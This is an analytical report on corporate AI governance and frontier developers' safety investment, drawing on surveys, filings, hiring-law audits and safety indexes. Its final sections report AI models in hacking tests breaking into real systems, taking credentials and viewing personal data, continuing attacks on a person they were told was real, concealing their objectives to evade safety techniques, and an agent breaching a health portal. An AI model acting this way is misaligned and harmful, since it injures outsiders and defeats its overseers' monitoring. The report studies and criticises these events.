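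Presto and Nate got into trouble for crediting AI with work that staff were doing. In many systems, human review is a safety measure. A hospital, for example, would want a doctor to check what its software recommends. But if investors pay more for a system that runs without people, a company has reason to hide its reviewers or get rid of them. The AI label can then make the product less safe as well as the advertising less honest. None of the five cases was about a false safety claim, so they offer little guidance on how the SEC would treat a company that exaggerated its testing.

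It is less clear how much investors reward the AI label itself. Ante and Saggu's *Quantifying a firm's AI engagement* used annual reports from 3,395 Nasdaq companies between 2010 and 2022 to identify AI stocks. In the three months after ChatGPT's release, those stocks gained 17.25% more than expected, compared with 11.59% for other companies. Both groups beat expectations by a wide margin, so the gap of 5.66 percentage points between them is more informative than either figure.

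That gap doesn't show that investors fell for a label, because Ante and Saggu counted keywords, which can't distinguish a company with working AI from one that only mentions it. Most of the companies had also used the words before ChatGPT made them so attractive, unlike the drinks company that turned to blockchain in December 2017. A better test would follow Cheng and colleagues by sorting companies according to whether their first AI announcement was speculative or described existing work, then checking whether the speculative companies' gains disappear.

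### Where AI differs from blockchain

Cheng and colleagues warned in 2019 that few firms had developed successful blockchain projects. Most of the corporate uses that promoters promised never came about. AI has already got much further. In Bean's surveys, the share of organisations using AI in production at scale rose from under 5% in 2024 to 39% in 2026. Executives reported these figures themselves, but customers can also see the results.

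Big data is therefore a better guide than blockchain to what may happen to AI in companies. Managers may stop saying "AI-first" because using AI has become ordinary, just as they stopped saying "big data". Experience with data ethics suggests that controls won't necessarily improve as the technology becomes routine, and that firms may need laws or pressure from customers to make them strengthen those controls.

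False claims about AI are also more dangerous because AI is useful. Long Blockchain never ran a blockchain, so it mostly hurt investors. A company that exaggerates its AI safeguards may be running a real system that approves loans or advises patients thousands of times a day, so it can hurt its customers too.

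## Safety practice in companies that use AI

A customer who relies on a bank's chatbot or loan software usually has only the bank's assurance that it is safe. Researchers have tried to find out more by questioning executives, reading what companies publish, and checking whether employers obey a particular law. The share of companies that do well ranges from 2% to 85%, depending on the question.

### Pressure to announce and pressure to carry out

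Bughin (2024), in *Doing versus Saying*, examined how far large global firms had put responsible AI into practice and what distinguished those that had. Social pressure was linked more to designing a responsible AI programme, which Bughin calls "saying", than to implementing it, while competitive pressure was linked more to implementation. This may be because the two pressures call for different responses. A bank criticised in newspapers can publish AI principles within a week, but one losing customers because a competitor's chatbot makes fewer mistakes has to fix its own chatbot. Firms with good data, suitable computer systems and skilled staff were also further along at every stage, so some firms that only announced a programme may have lacked the means to carry it out.

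Bughin had earlier described a survey, probably the same one, in Network Readiness Index's *Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (2023). It covered ten practices at more than 1,500 of the world's largest listed companies in ten countries. About 80% of the companies had started on responsible AI in some form. The average company had four of the practices, and only 2% had all ten. Companies that used AI for more purposes had done more, but technology companies were no further ahead than others.

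About 30% of the surveyed companies called responsible AI a top priority, often because they wanted to catch up with their peers. Bughin found no visible link between a company's responsible AI practices and its returns on AI. A firm that adopts controls to match its competitors, without seeing any return, looks a lot like a follower in Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's bandwagon model. "Implementation" here means only that a practice is in use, not that it works. The survey is at least three years old, so it predates many responsible AI programmes.

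Competition for staff can also encourage firms to announce AI principles. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital’s Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected the AI principles of more than 8,700 firms by hand and linked them to the firms' job advertisements, academic publications and patents. They argue that firms commit to principles to recruit AI scientists, who care about responsible AI. An applicant can read a company's principles before accepting a job, but will probably learn how much power the ethics team has only after starting.

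### What 2,972 companies disclose

*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, is the largest study of what companies say about their AI controls. The researchers gathered annual reports, privacy policies, web pages and similar documents from 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model used the documents to fill in a standard questionnaire, entering an answer only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample. The researchers also invited companies to correct and add to the results, but only 14 actively took part, so the findings come almost entirely from published statements.

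| What the company reports | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% | 1,299 |
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% | 1,189 |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% | 921 |
| Any impact assessment of its AI | 28% | 836 |
| Following a formal governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% | 369 |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% | 80 |

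There are about three and a half strategies for every policy on human oversight. Even if all 369 companies with an oversight policy also had a strategy, 930 companies would have published a strategy without one. (The study gives 28.7% in one place as the share that follow a formal framework. This must be a slip, because the next sentence says that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework.)

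Of the 2,972 companies in the study, 836 report at least one type of impact assessment and the other 72% report none. The most common type is a data protection assessment, reported by 18% of companies. European law already requires these assessments for some uses of personal data. Only 7% report a human rights assessment and 5% an ethical one. A bank could therefore have checked that its loan software handles personal data lawfully without checking whether it rejects applicants unfairly.

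About 240 of the 836 companies with an impact assessment (28.7%) also report a policy on human oversight, compared with about 129 of the other 2,136 (6%). Companies that take AI risk seriously may do both. But some companies also publish more about AI than others, which makes them more likely to mention both practices.

A company may have a practice it doesn't disclose, and Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO acknowledge that silence "does not confirm inaction". A hospital group could keep an excellent register of its AI systems and see no reason to tell its shareholders, but companies routinely mention board committees in their annual reports. Some of the gap between 40% and 2.7% must come from this difference in what companies usually publish. Companies can also publish a policy and ignore it, so the true share with effective human oversight could be higher or lower than 12.4%.

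Of the 2,972 companies, about 9% say they have controls against biased AI, and 2% of those, or about five companies, mention a third-party audit. A company would want to advertise an independent audit, so few others are likely to have one.

The frameworks that companies name are also weaker evidence of commitment to safety than they seem. Just over half of the companies that follow a framework cite the European Union's AI Act, which is a law. Some of them are not bound by the Act and follow it voluntarily, but for those that are bound by it, citing it shows little commitment beyond what the law already requires.

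### What executives say, and who asks them

Surveys can cover controls that companies don't publish, but most of the large ones come from firms that sell help with responsible AI. PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026) ends with an invitation to contact PwC about the problems it describes. According to a 2025 survey by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, many companies are "chasing the label, not the substance", and the article about the survey recommends two of BCG's own testing tools. McKinsey has published two editions of its survey, *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* and *State of AI trust in 2026*. EY ran two rounds of its survey in 2025 and reported them in *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) and *Companies advancing responsible AI governance linked to better business outcomes* (2025).

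| Survey | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, first edition | More than 750 leaders in 38 countries | Average maturity of 2.0 on a scale of 0 to 4 |
| McKinsey, December 2025 to January 2026 | About 500 organisations | Average maturity of 2.3 |
| EY, March and April 2025 | 975 senior executives in 21 countries | A third of companies have controls for every part of EY's framework |
| EY, summer 2025 | 975 senior executives in 21 countries | The average company has seven of ten measures |
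| BCG, 2025 | 1,221 respondents in 70 countries | 85% are implementing responsible AI, and 25% have a fully mature programme |
| PwC Ireland, 2026 | Irish organisations | 77% have moved from policy to practice, and 77% struggle to turn principles into routine work |

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring progress. McKinsey's score of 2.3 therefore can't be converted into EY's seven measures. It also isn't strictly comparable with McKinsey's earlier 2.0, because the later survey covered fewer organisations and added a category for controls on AI agents. Those controls were among the weakest areas, so adding them probably lowered the overall average, and the score for the original categories may have risen by more than 0.3.

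Some of the programmes that BCG considers superficial may just be new. The share of companies implementing responsible AI rose from 52% in 2022 to 85% in 2025, while the share with a fully mature programme rose from 16% to 25%. Mature programmes therefore fell only slightly as a share of all programmes, from about 31% to 29%. Nearly a third of the programmes in the 2025 survey were less than a year old, so few of those are likely to be mature. Counting how many of these young programmes have working tests by 2028 would be a better way to tell whether companies only want the label.

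A consultancy can win business by finding that companies are unprepared, but the executives it surveys have reason to say that things are going well. These opposing biases may not cancel out. In BCG's *Many Large Organizations Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* (2021), 55% of respondents rated their programmes as more mature than BCG did.

In EY's first round, 18% of chief executives said their company had strong controls for fairness and bias, compared with an average of 33% for all senior executives. Chief executives may know less about the details, but other executives may run these controls and so have a reason to rate them generously.

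In the second round, EY described five AI risks and asked executives to pick suitable controls for them. On average, only 12% answered correctly. Among chief risk officers, whose job this is, the figure was 11%. Guessing would produce about the same result if each question had eight options and one right answer. Not every executive needs to know the right control, since specialists can choose it. But if these executives can't recognise a suitable control, their statement that the company has seven of ten measures in place is weak evidence to outsiders that the measures work.

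The surveys disagree even more about how often AI goes wrong. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported an AI incident. In EY's second round, 99% reported financial losses from AI-related risks. In *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*, a survey by the IT services company Infosys, 95% had experienced an incident within two years. EY counted harm to sustainability goals and breaches of AI regulations among the risks, which probably explains some of the difference. A company's claim that responsible AI has reduced its incidents therefore means little unless the company says what it counted as an incident.

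PwC's Irish survey is useful because it asked about specific tasks and compared the answers with an American survey. In Ireland, 16% of respondents called their monitoring of AI very effective, compared with 45% in America. Yet the Irish respondents were more likely to have a person check what AI agents do (72% against 52%). They may have more human checks but less monitoring of other kinds, or they may rate themselves more modestly. Almost all the Irish percentages fit a sample of 43, so a few organisations could have moved any of them by several points.

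A gap between written policy and routine checking also appears outside the consultancies' surveys. Blasco-Arcas and Lee cite Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* as finding that three quarters of organisations have adopted policies on using AI, but fewer than half monitor their systems for accuracy or misuse. Monitoring takes more staff time than writing a policy because it continues every week.

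### Plans to spend

Most organisations in McKinsey's first survey planned to invest more than $1 million in responsible AI over the following year. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is 0.01% of revenue. Among companies with higher revenue, about as many were investing at the highest level as at the lowest. McKinsey's definition of this investment includes specialist staff, technical systems and "legal or professional services support", which consultancies sell.

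In the 2026 edition of McKinsey's survey, organisations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI had much higher maturity scores and were far more likely to report that AI had substantially raised their profits. McKinsey concludes that responsible AI helps companies get value from AI. It may, but a company that can spend $25 million this way is probably large and already uses a lot of AI, and either would help explain its profits.

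Other surveys record opinions about spending. Half the organisations in EY's first round said they were making "significant to extensive" investments in governance for new AI technologies, a description that could cover anything from hiring one lawyer to setting up a department. In Ireland, 65% of respondents told PwC they didn't have enough resources for responsible AI.

Plans are also a poor guide to what companies end up spending. EY's *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026) reports a survey of 534 senior American leaders, most of whose organisations were investing in AI. A year earlier, 35% of such leaders had expected to be spending $10 million or more on AI by the time of this survey, but only 23% were. Similarly, 18% had expected AI to take at least half of their total budget, but it did for only 3%. These figures cover all AI spending. Plans for safety spending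 might be more reliable because they are smaller, or less reliable because a safety check is easier to postpone than the product it checks.

The same survey found that 82% of leaders were concerned about the cost of running AI models. Some safety measures add to that cost. A company that uses a second model to check everything its chatbot writes pays to run both, and a manager looking for savings may consider cutting the second one first. The survey didn't cover whether companies cut safety measures to save money, and more companies were considering expanding their use of AI than reducing it because of costs.

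### A hiring law that employers apply to themselves

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a test that depends less on what executives say. The law took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or recommends job candidates. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and give candidates certain notices.

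*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) explains that an independent auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each race and gender category. This is the category's selection rate divided by the highest category's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a low ratio can still comply.

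Few employers published audits or notices. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of 19 audits in the first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

Those figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with no published audit might use no such software, or might believe that its software falls outside the definition because a manager makes the final decision. It might also have withheld a bad result, or never have audited its software. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Even so, the silence is more troubling here than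 in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study, because the law requires covered employers to publish.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city's department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In an announcement reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

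Employers may behave differently now. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warned in November that the department had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and that businesses should expect tougher enforcement. If many more audits appear over the next year, that would suggest employers had been responding to the small chance of getting caught, but it would not show that their hiring had become fairer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work on the same tool and both satisfy the law.

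### Who is in charge

People who work on responsible AI often say nobody has clear authority over it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that responsibility is "widely shared but rarely owned", because few companies say who must apply their principles in daily work. One adviser said companies base their principles on "what they're already doing", which makes current practice look legitimate. Such principles can't change a company's decisions, because its existing practice already meets them. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also lacked authority and had to rely on persuasion.

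In PwC's Irish sample, responsibility for controlling AI most often lay with the data and AI teams (28%) or with several departments together (28%). No respondent named a business unit as the main owner. So at many companies the people who build an AI system also lead the effort to control it, while the department that wants it for its customers isn't accountable for the risks. In BCG's survey, 87% of respondents said their company answered mainly to internal groups, such as the board, for its use of AI, and only 7.5% named outside regulators.

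In McKinsey's 2026 survey, organisations that had given a specific function clear ownership of responsible AI had an average maturity score of 2.6, against 1.8 for those that had not. Some of that gap may exist because governance is part of the score. A function that owns responsible AI may also have no power to stop a project.

### What an ISO certificate can show

A company that wants to show its good intentions can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks whether the company has these processes and follows them. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, not whether a particular chatbot gives accurate answers.

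Companies rarely mention the standards behind ISO certificates, so the certificates are probably still uncommon. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO study, 10% of the companies that followed a formal framework, or about 39 companies, cited ISO/IEC standards on AI.

ISO 14001, an older standard for environmental management, works in much the same way, and researchers could compare certification with pollution records. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied thousands of American facilities and found in 2005 that certified ones reduced their emissions more than others did. In 2011, Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly performed better than those that implemented it poorly, although both groups held the same certificate. Certified companies therefore seem to perform better on average, but the certificate doesn't show the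 large differences between them.

A company's pledge is less reliable when no one audits it. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2024), in *Do socially responsible firms walk the talk?*, examined companies that had signed a public statement promising to serve workers, communities and others as well as shareholders. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often than similar companies, and didn't improve after signing. Companies with a poor record may have had the most to gain from signing.

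The comparison with ISO 14001 could be too favorable to AI certification, because a factory's emissions are much easier to measure than the accidents that controls on AI prevent. A company may certify only part of its business. A customer should therefore ask whether the certificate covers the product it is buying, which controls the company left out, and what the auditor told the company to fix.

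### Telefónica and TELUS

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO include case studies of some of the 14 companies that took part. The companies supplied most of the information, and nobody verified it independently. The accounts are therefore likely to be favourable, which makes their omissions interesting. The table applies the five questions about ceremonial and substantive adoption to two telecommunications companies. It covers the whole AI governance programme at Telefónica of Spain and a single commitment by TELUS of Canada.

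| Question | Telefónica's AI governance | TELUS's ban on AI images of Indigenous Peoples |
|---|---|---|
| Has it changed a decision? | No example given | Yes, TELUS gave up a use of AI |
| What does it cost? | Staff time for training, reviews and specialist roles, with no amounts given | Probably little |
| Who can stop a project? | The compliance chief oversees the programme, but the account mentions no power to stop a launch | An Indigenous Advisory Council advised TELUS, which made the decision |
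| Can outsiders check it? | The account mentions no independent audit | Partly, because people can see the images TELUS publishes |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated, though a breach could embarrass the company |

Telefónica's programme is far larger. Its board approved a set of AI principles in 2024, each business unit has specially trained "Responsible AI Champions", and the company reviews its policies about every two years. Much of this may be useful, but the account describes offices, documents and courses without mentioning a product that Telefónica delayed, changed or dropped. One such case would be better evidence of safety practice than another committee, though the company may have several and have seen no reason to include them.

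With guidance from its Indigenous Advisory Council, TELUS became concerned that AI-generated images of First Nations, Inuit and Métis people could be inaccurate or offensive and repeat stereotypes. It then publicly promised not to use AI to generate images or art of Indigenous Peoples. This is a modest case of substantive adoption, because the company gave up something it could otherwise have done. But the promise was easy to make because TELUS can hire photographers instead, and it is little evidence of how carefully the company tests a chatbot that answers billing questions.

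The ban is at least specific enough to enforce. An employee can easily tell that an AI-generated picture of an Inuit family in a draft advertisement breaks the rule, but to object to a pricing model as unfair, they would first have to persuade colleagues about what "fair" means.

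## Safety investment in companies that build frontier AI

TELUS could keep its promise about AI images by hiring photographers, but a developer that promises to hold back a dangerous model may have to go without its most valuable product for months. Developers talk about AGI more than other companies do, and some warn that it could be catastrophic. If they believe those warnings, they should already be making large sacrifices for safety, and it is reasonable to check whether they are.

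### What outsiders can count

No developer is known to publish a full safety budget. Accounting rules don't require one, and a company like Meta spreads safety costs over several categories. Staff numbers are not much more informative, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could count as safety staff or as a product developer.

Team closures attract more attention than staff numbers but are also hard to interpret. Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员放弃股权辞职* (2026), a Chinese commentary, lists three safety teams that OpenAI dissolved within two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Members of a closed team may continue the same work elsewhere in the company. The Mission Alignment team also spent much of its time explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, so the label "safety team" fits it only loosely.

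Developers have recently begun to publish figures for computing power. In September 2026 Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its research that AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20.

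The 6% figure covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety. It is a share of the chips used for research and development, so it leaves out the chips that serve customers. If research and development used two thirds of a company's chips, 6% of those would be 4% of the total.

OpenAI's figure looks much larger, but the two companies' figures can't be compared without knowing how much work each one monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August and estimated that its new safety monitoring requires about 20% more computing. That overhead is a share of the monitored work. If that work used a quarter of a company's chips, a 20% overhead would be less than 5% of the company's total computing with the overhead included.

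Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to make such figures comparable. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the hours used and details such as the model and the type of work, then classify the jobs and publish the totals. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat if governments used it to verify a slowdown in AI development, but argue that further checks could hold the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to show that a company had cut its capabilities research from two thirds of its computing power to a fifth, but not to check a safety share of 6%, because the error could be as large as the share.

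Publications are the easiest sign of safety investment to count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a Google model to classify each as safety work or not, based on its title. The share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which surprised Finke. The margins of error overlapped or nearly did, so the ranking of the three companies is uncertain.

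Commenters on Finke's post found bigger problems. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on a separate alignment blog, which the count had missed. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of natural science, which lowers safety's share of its publications but doesn't reflect its work on frontier models. Most importantly, developers rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. If a company ran 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and published 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the capabilities projects, safety would make up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. Finke suggested that successful capabilities work might still be published after about six months, but a commenter replied that it rarely is.

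### What developers tell investors

Anthropic made its first public securities filing on October 26, 2026, to prepare for selling shares. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the filing's risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public. Anthropic warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also admits that pursuing better models could conflict with safety, because capabilities might advance faster than it can develop and test matching safeguards.

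According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic states that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and calls its safeguards "incomplete". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it, because the company's models do a growing share of its research, including safety research.

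Critics disagree about whether this is too much or too little. Mills calls the risk factors the wildest in the history of such filings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the same document plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both views can be right. No earlier company had told investors that its product might endanger humanity. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan, while the filing attributes the worry more vaguely to people inside and outside the company.

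Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers what could go wrong for shareholders but has little about the risks to everybody else. Securities law requires this focus, but it means the length of the risk section is a poor measure of safety investment. Lawyers add warnings to protect the company from lawsuits, and a warning doesn't commit the company to any action.

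SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, also warns investors about AI risks in its *S-1/A*. It says that the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of its AI system Grok carry heightened risks, including exploitative images made without consent, and that new laws might force it to restrict such features. SpaceX presents the modes as giving users more flexibility and control. Investors learn from this that the company knows about a risk and has chosen to accept it, which is more informative than a general statement that AI can cause harm.

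OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, but it submitted one confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September it ruled out going public in 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) gives safety as the reason. Postponing an IPO may spare a company some investor pressure, but it doesn't slow model training.

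### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to a new Superalignment team. This was the most precise promise of safety investment that any developer had made. The team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, was to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people.

Those last words made the pledge much smaller than it sounded, because they tied the amount to the computing capacity OpenAI had in July 2023, and the company kept buying chips. If its capacity had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been a little over 1% of the total by July 2027. The announcement also didn't specify whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end.

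Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI never published an account of what the team used, so outsiders can't check these people's claims against company figures, though Leike's public complaint is consistent with them.

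The team published experiments on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI funded $10 million in grants for outside researchers. So the team did not exist only for show, but it apparently lost the argument for resources. Staff at OpenAI could see the shortfall, but customers and regulators could not, and the pledge did not require the company to report it. If OpenAI had published how many chips the team requested and received each quarter, the problem would have been exposed within months.

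### Nine companies, seven graders

The best-known attempt to compare developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, published in July, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, research and news reports up to June 3, plus a survey the institute sent to the companies. Each expert graded each area from A to F, and the institute averaged the grades.

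| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Winter 2025 grade | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D | F | No |
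| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | D- | F | No |

Existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a catastrophe on the largest scale, was the weakest area. No company scored above C- according to the institute's summary, or above D+ according to its table. The top three companies are the three that Anthony Aguirre of the institute lists as openly trying to build AGI, and the graders consider even them badly prepared for it.

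All three also got their highest grade for information sharing. This may be because publishing a document costs less than controlling a very capable model. It may also be because nobody yet knows how to control one. In that case, the low grades partly reflect an unsolved scientific problem, and a company could spend a great deal and still not earn a B.

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score 0.02 below the boundary, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gap of about 0.7 between Google DeepMind and Meta is much more substantial.

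The most important objection is that the Future of Life Institute benefits from bad grades, because they support the multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation it launched in February 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several graders are prominent advocates who share the institute's concerns. One of them, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress "scandalous" in a comment published with the results. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether the less outspoken graders were more lenient.

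Graders like these would probably mark every company too harshly, which would lower the grades more than it would change the ranking. But they could also distort the ranking, because a grader who worries about extinction may favour a company whose leaders talk about it. Mistral raised a different objection, telling Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to build the safety controls they need. This is a fair objection for a customer's chatbot, but less persuasive for catastrophic misuse, since a malicious customer won't build the controls.

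The five companies that answered the survey are the five with the highest scores. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, or the other four may have lost marks by not answering. A developer that does careful work in private could still get an F.

Companies can also aim for a higher grade rather than greater safety. The Future of Life Institute's website lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and for several of them the first suggestion is to publish a safety framework. A company that did only this might well get a higher grade. The grades are therefore most useful where they rest on facts anyone can check, such as whether a company has rewritten a promise.

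### A safety framework before and after revision

The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The graders called this "moving goalposts". Anthropic is the clearest example because its original promise was the firmest. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and replaced it with a rewritten third version on February 24, 2026.

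| Clause | 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind the models | Anthropic pauses training of more powerful models | No automatic pause. Anthropic relies on a safety roadmap, risk reports and outside scrutiny |
| What it publishes | Results of its evaluations after release, where possible | Risk Reports every three to six months |
| Who sees the evidence | The board and the trust that helps to govern the company | Outside reviewers as well, in some cases |
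| What depends on other companies | The pause applied regardless of ordinary competitors, with an exception for extreme emergencies | Some future safeguards may be impossible unless the whole industry acts |

Anthropic gave several reasons. According to Huxiu, the company said that the boundaries between levels of danger had turned out vaguer than expected and that a rigid pause was unworkable. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a personal blog post, describes the argument that some protections need collective action. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would help nobody.

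The first reason, that the boundaries are vague, is partly convincing. If testers can't tell whether a model has crossed a line, a rule that depends on the line will lead to arguments rather than pauses. But Anthropic could have responded by stopping earlier, to leave a margin for error, and it chose to give itself more discretion instead. Huxiu asks why the company emphasized the promise so heavily if the boundaries were vague all along. Anthropic also could have made the argument about competitors as easily in 2023 as in 2026.

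The new clauses are easier to check than the old one. Anyone can see whether a report has come out within six months, whereas only Anthropic's own staff could judge whether its safeguards had fallen behind. The new clauses are also far less burdensome to follow, so the revision could improve disclosure while reducing the chance that the company ever stops.

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Mills reports that the October filing lists $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments regardless of demand. Huxiu argues that a company with so much computing power on order will find it very hard to slow down. The minimum payments would continue during a pause in training, though the company could still earn money by using the chips to serve customers.

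OpenAI had loosened its own rules earlier, in its April 2025 framework, which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would do this only after confirming that the risks had changed, and would announce it publicly. Though their wording differs, both companies have made their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do.

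It is just as unclear who can stop a launch. The index's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a more unusual arrangement. Trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a majority of its directors, while the seven founders will collectively hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the directors elected by the trustees stopped a model, so the arrangement is still untested.

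### When safety tests did harm

In 2026 several developers' models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed four such models in its filing. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, and a similar failure occurred in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

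These are examples of means-ends decoupling. The testers ran the tests a safety policy requires, to find out whether the models were dangerous before anyone got hurt, but the tests themselves exposed outsiders to harm. Companies and a government institute all had the same kind of trouble, so the usual methods for isolating a model are probably not good enough.

The UK institute then replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked as often as before, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A developer that tested a model's judgement by asking it questions could therefore miss this behaviour.

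More spending won't necessarily close this gap. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". If so, a developer could double the computing power it uses for safety tests and still learn less from them than before.

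The number of incidents is a poor way to rank developers on safety, because a company that never tests its models' hacking skills can't have an accident while doing so, and one that keeps quiet will look safer than one that reports. Anthropic published its investigations, along with its finding that the models had not tried to evade oversight. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, but it was slow to report at least one of them. An agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, and the government heard about it only in September. A fairer measure would be the time between an incident and the first warning to the people affected, which every developer could report.

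### Costs that developers have accepted

Some developers have held back products they could have sold. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that Anthropic did not release its Mythos model widely, but used it with partners to find and fix security flaws. Selling a powerful hacking tool to everyone would have earned more in the short run, though the partnerships also brought Anthropic publicity and close ties with large customers.

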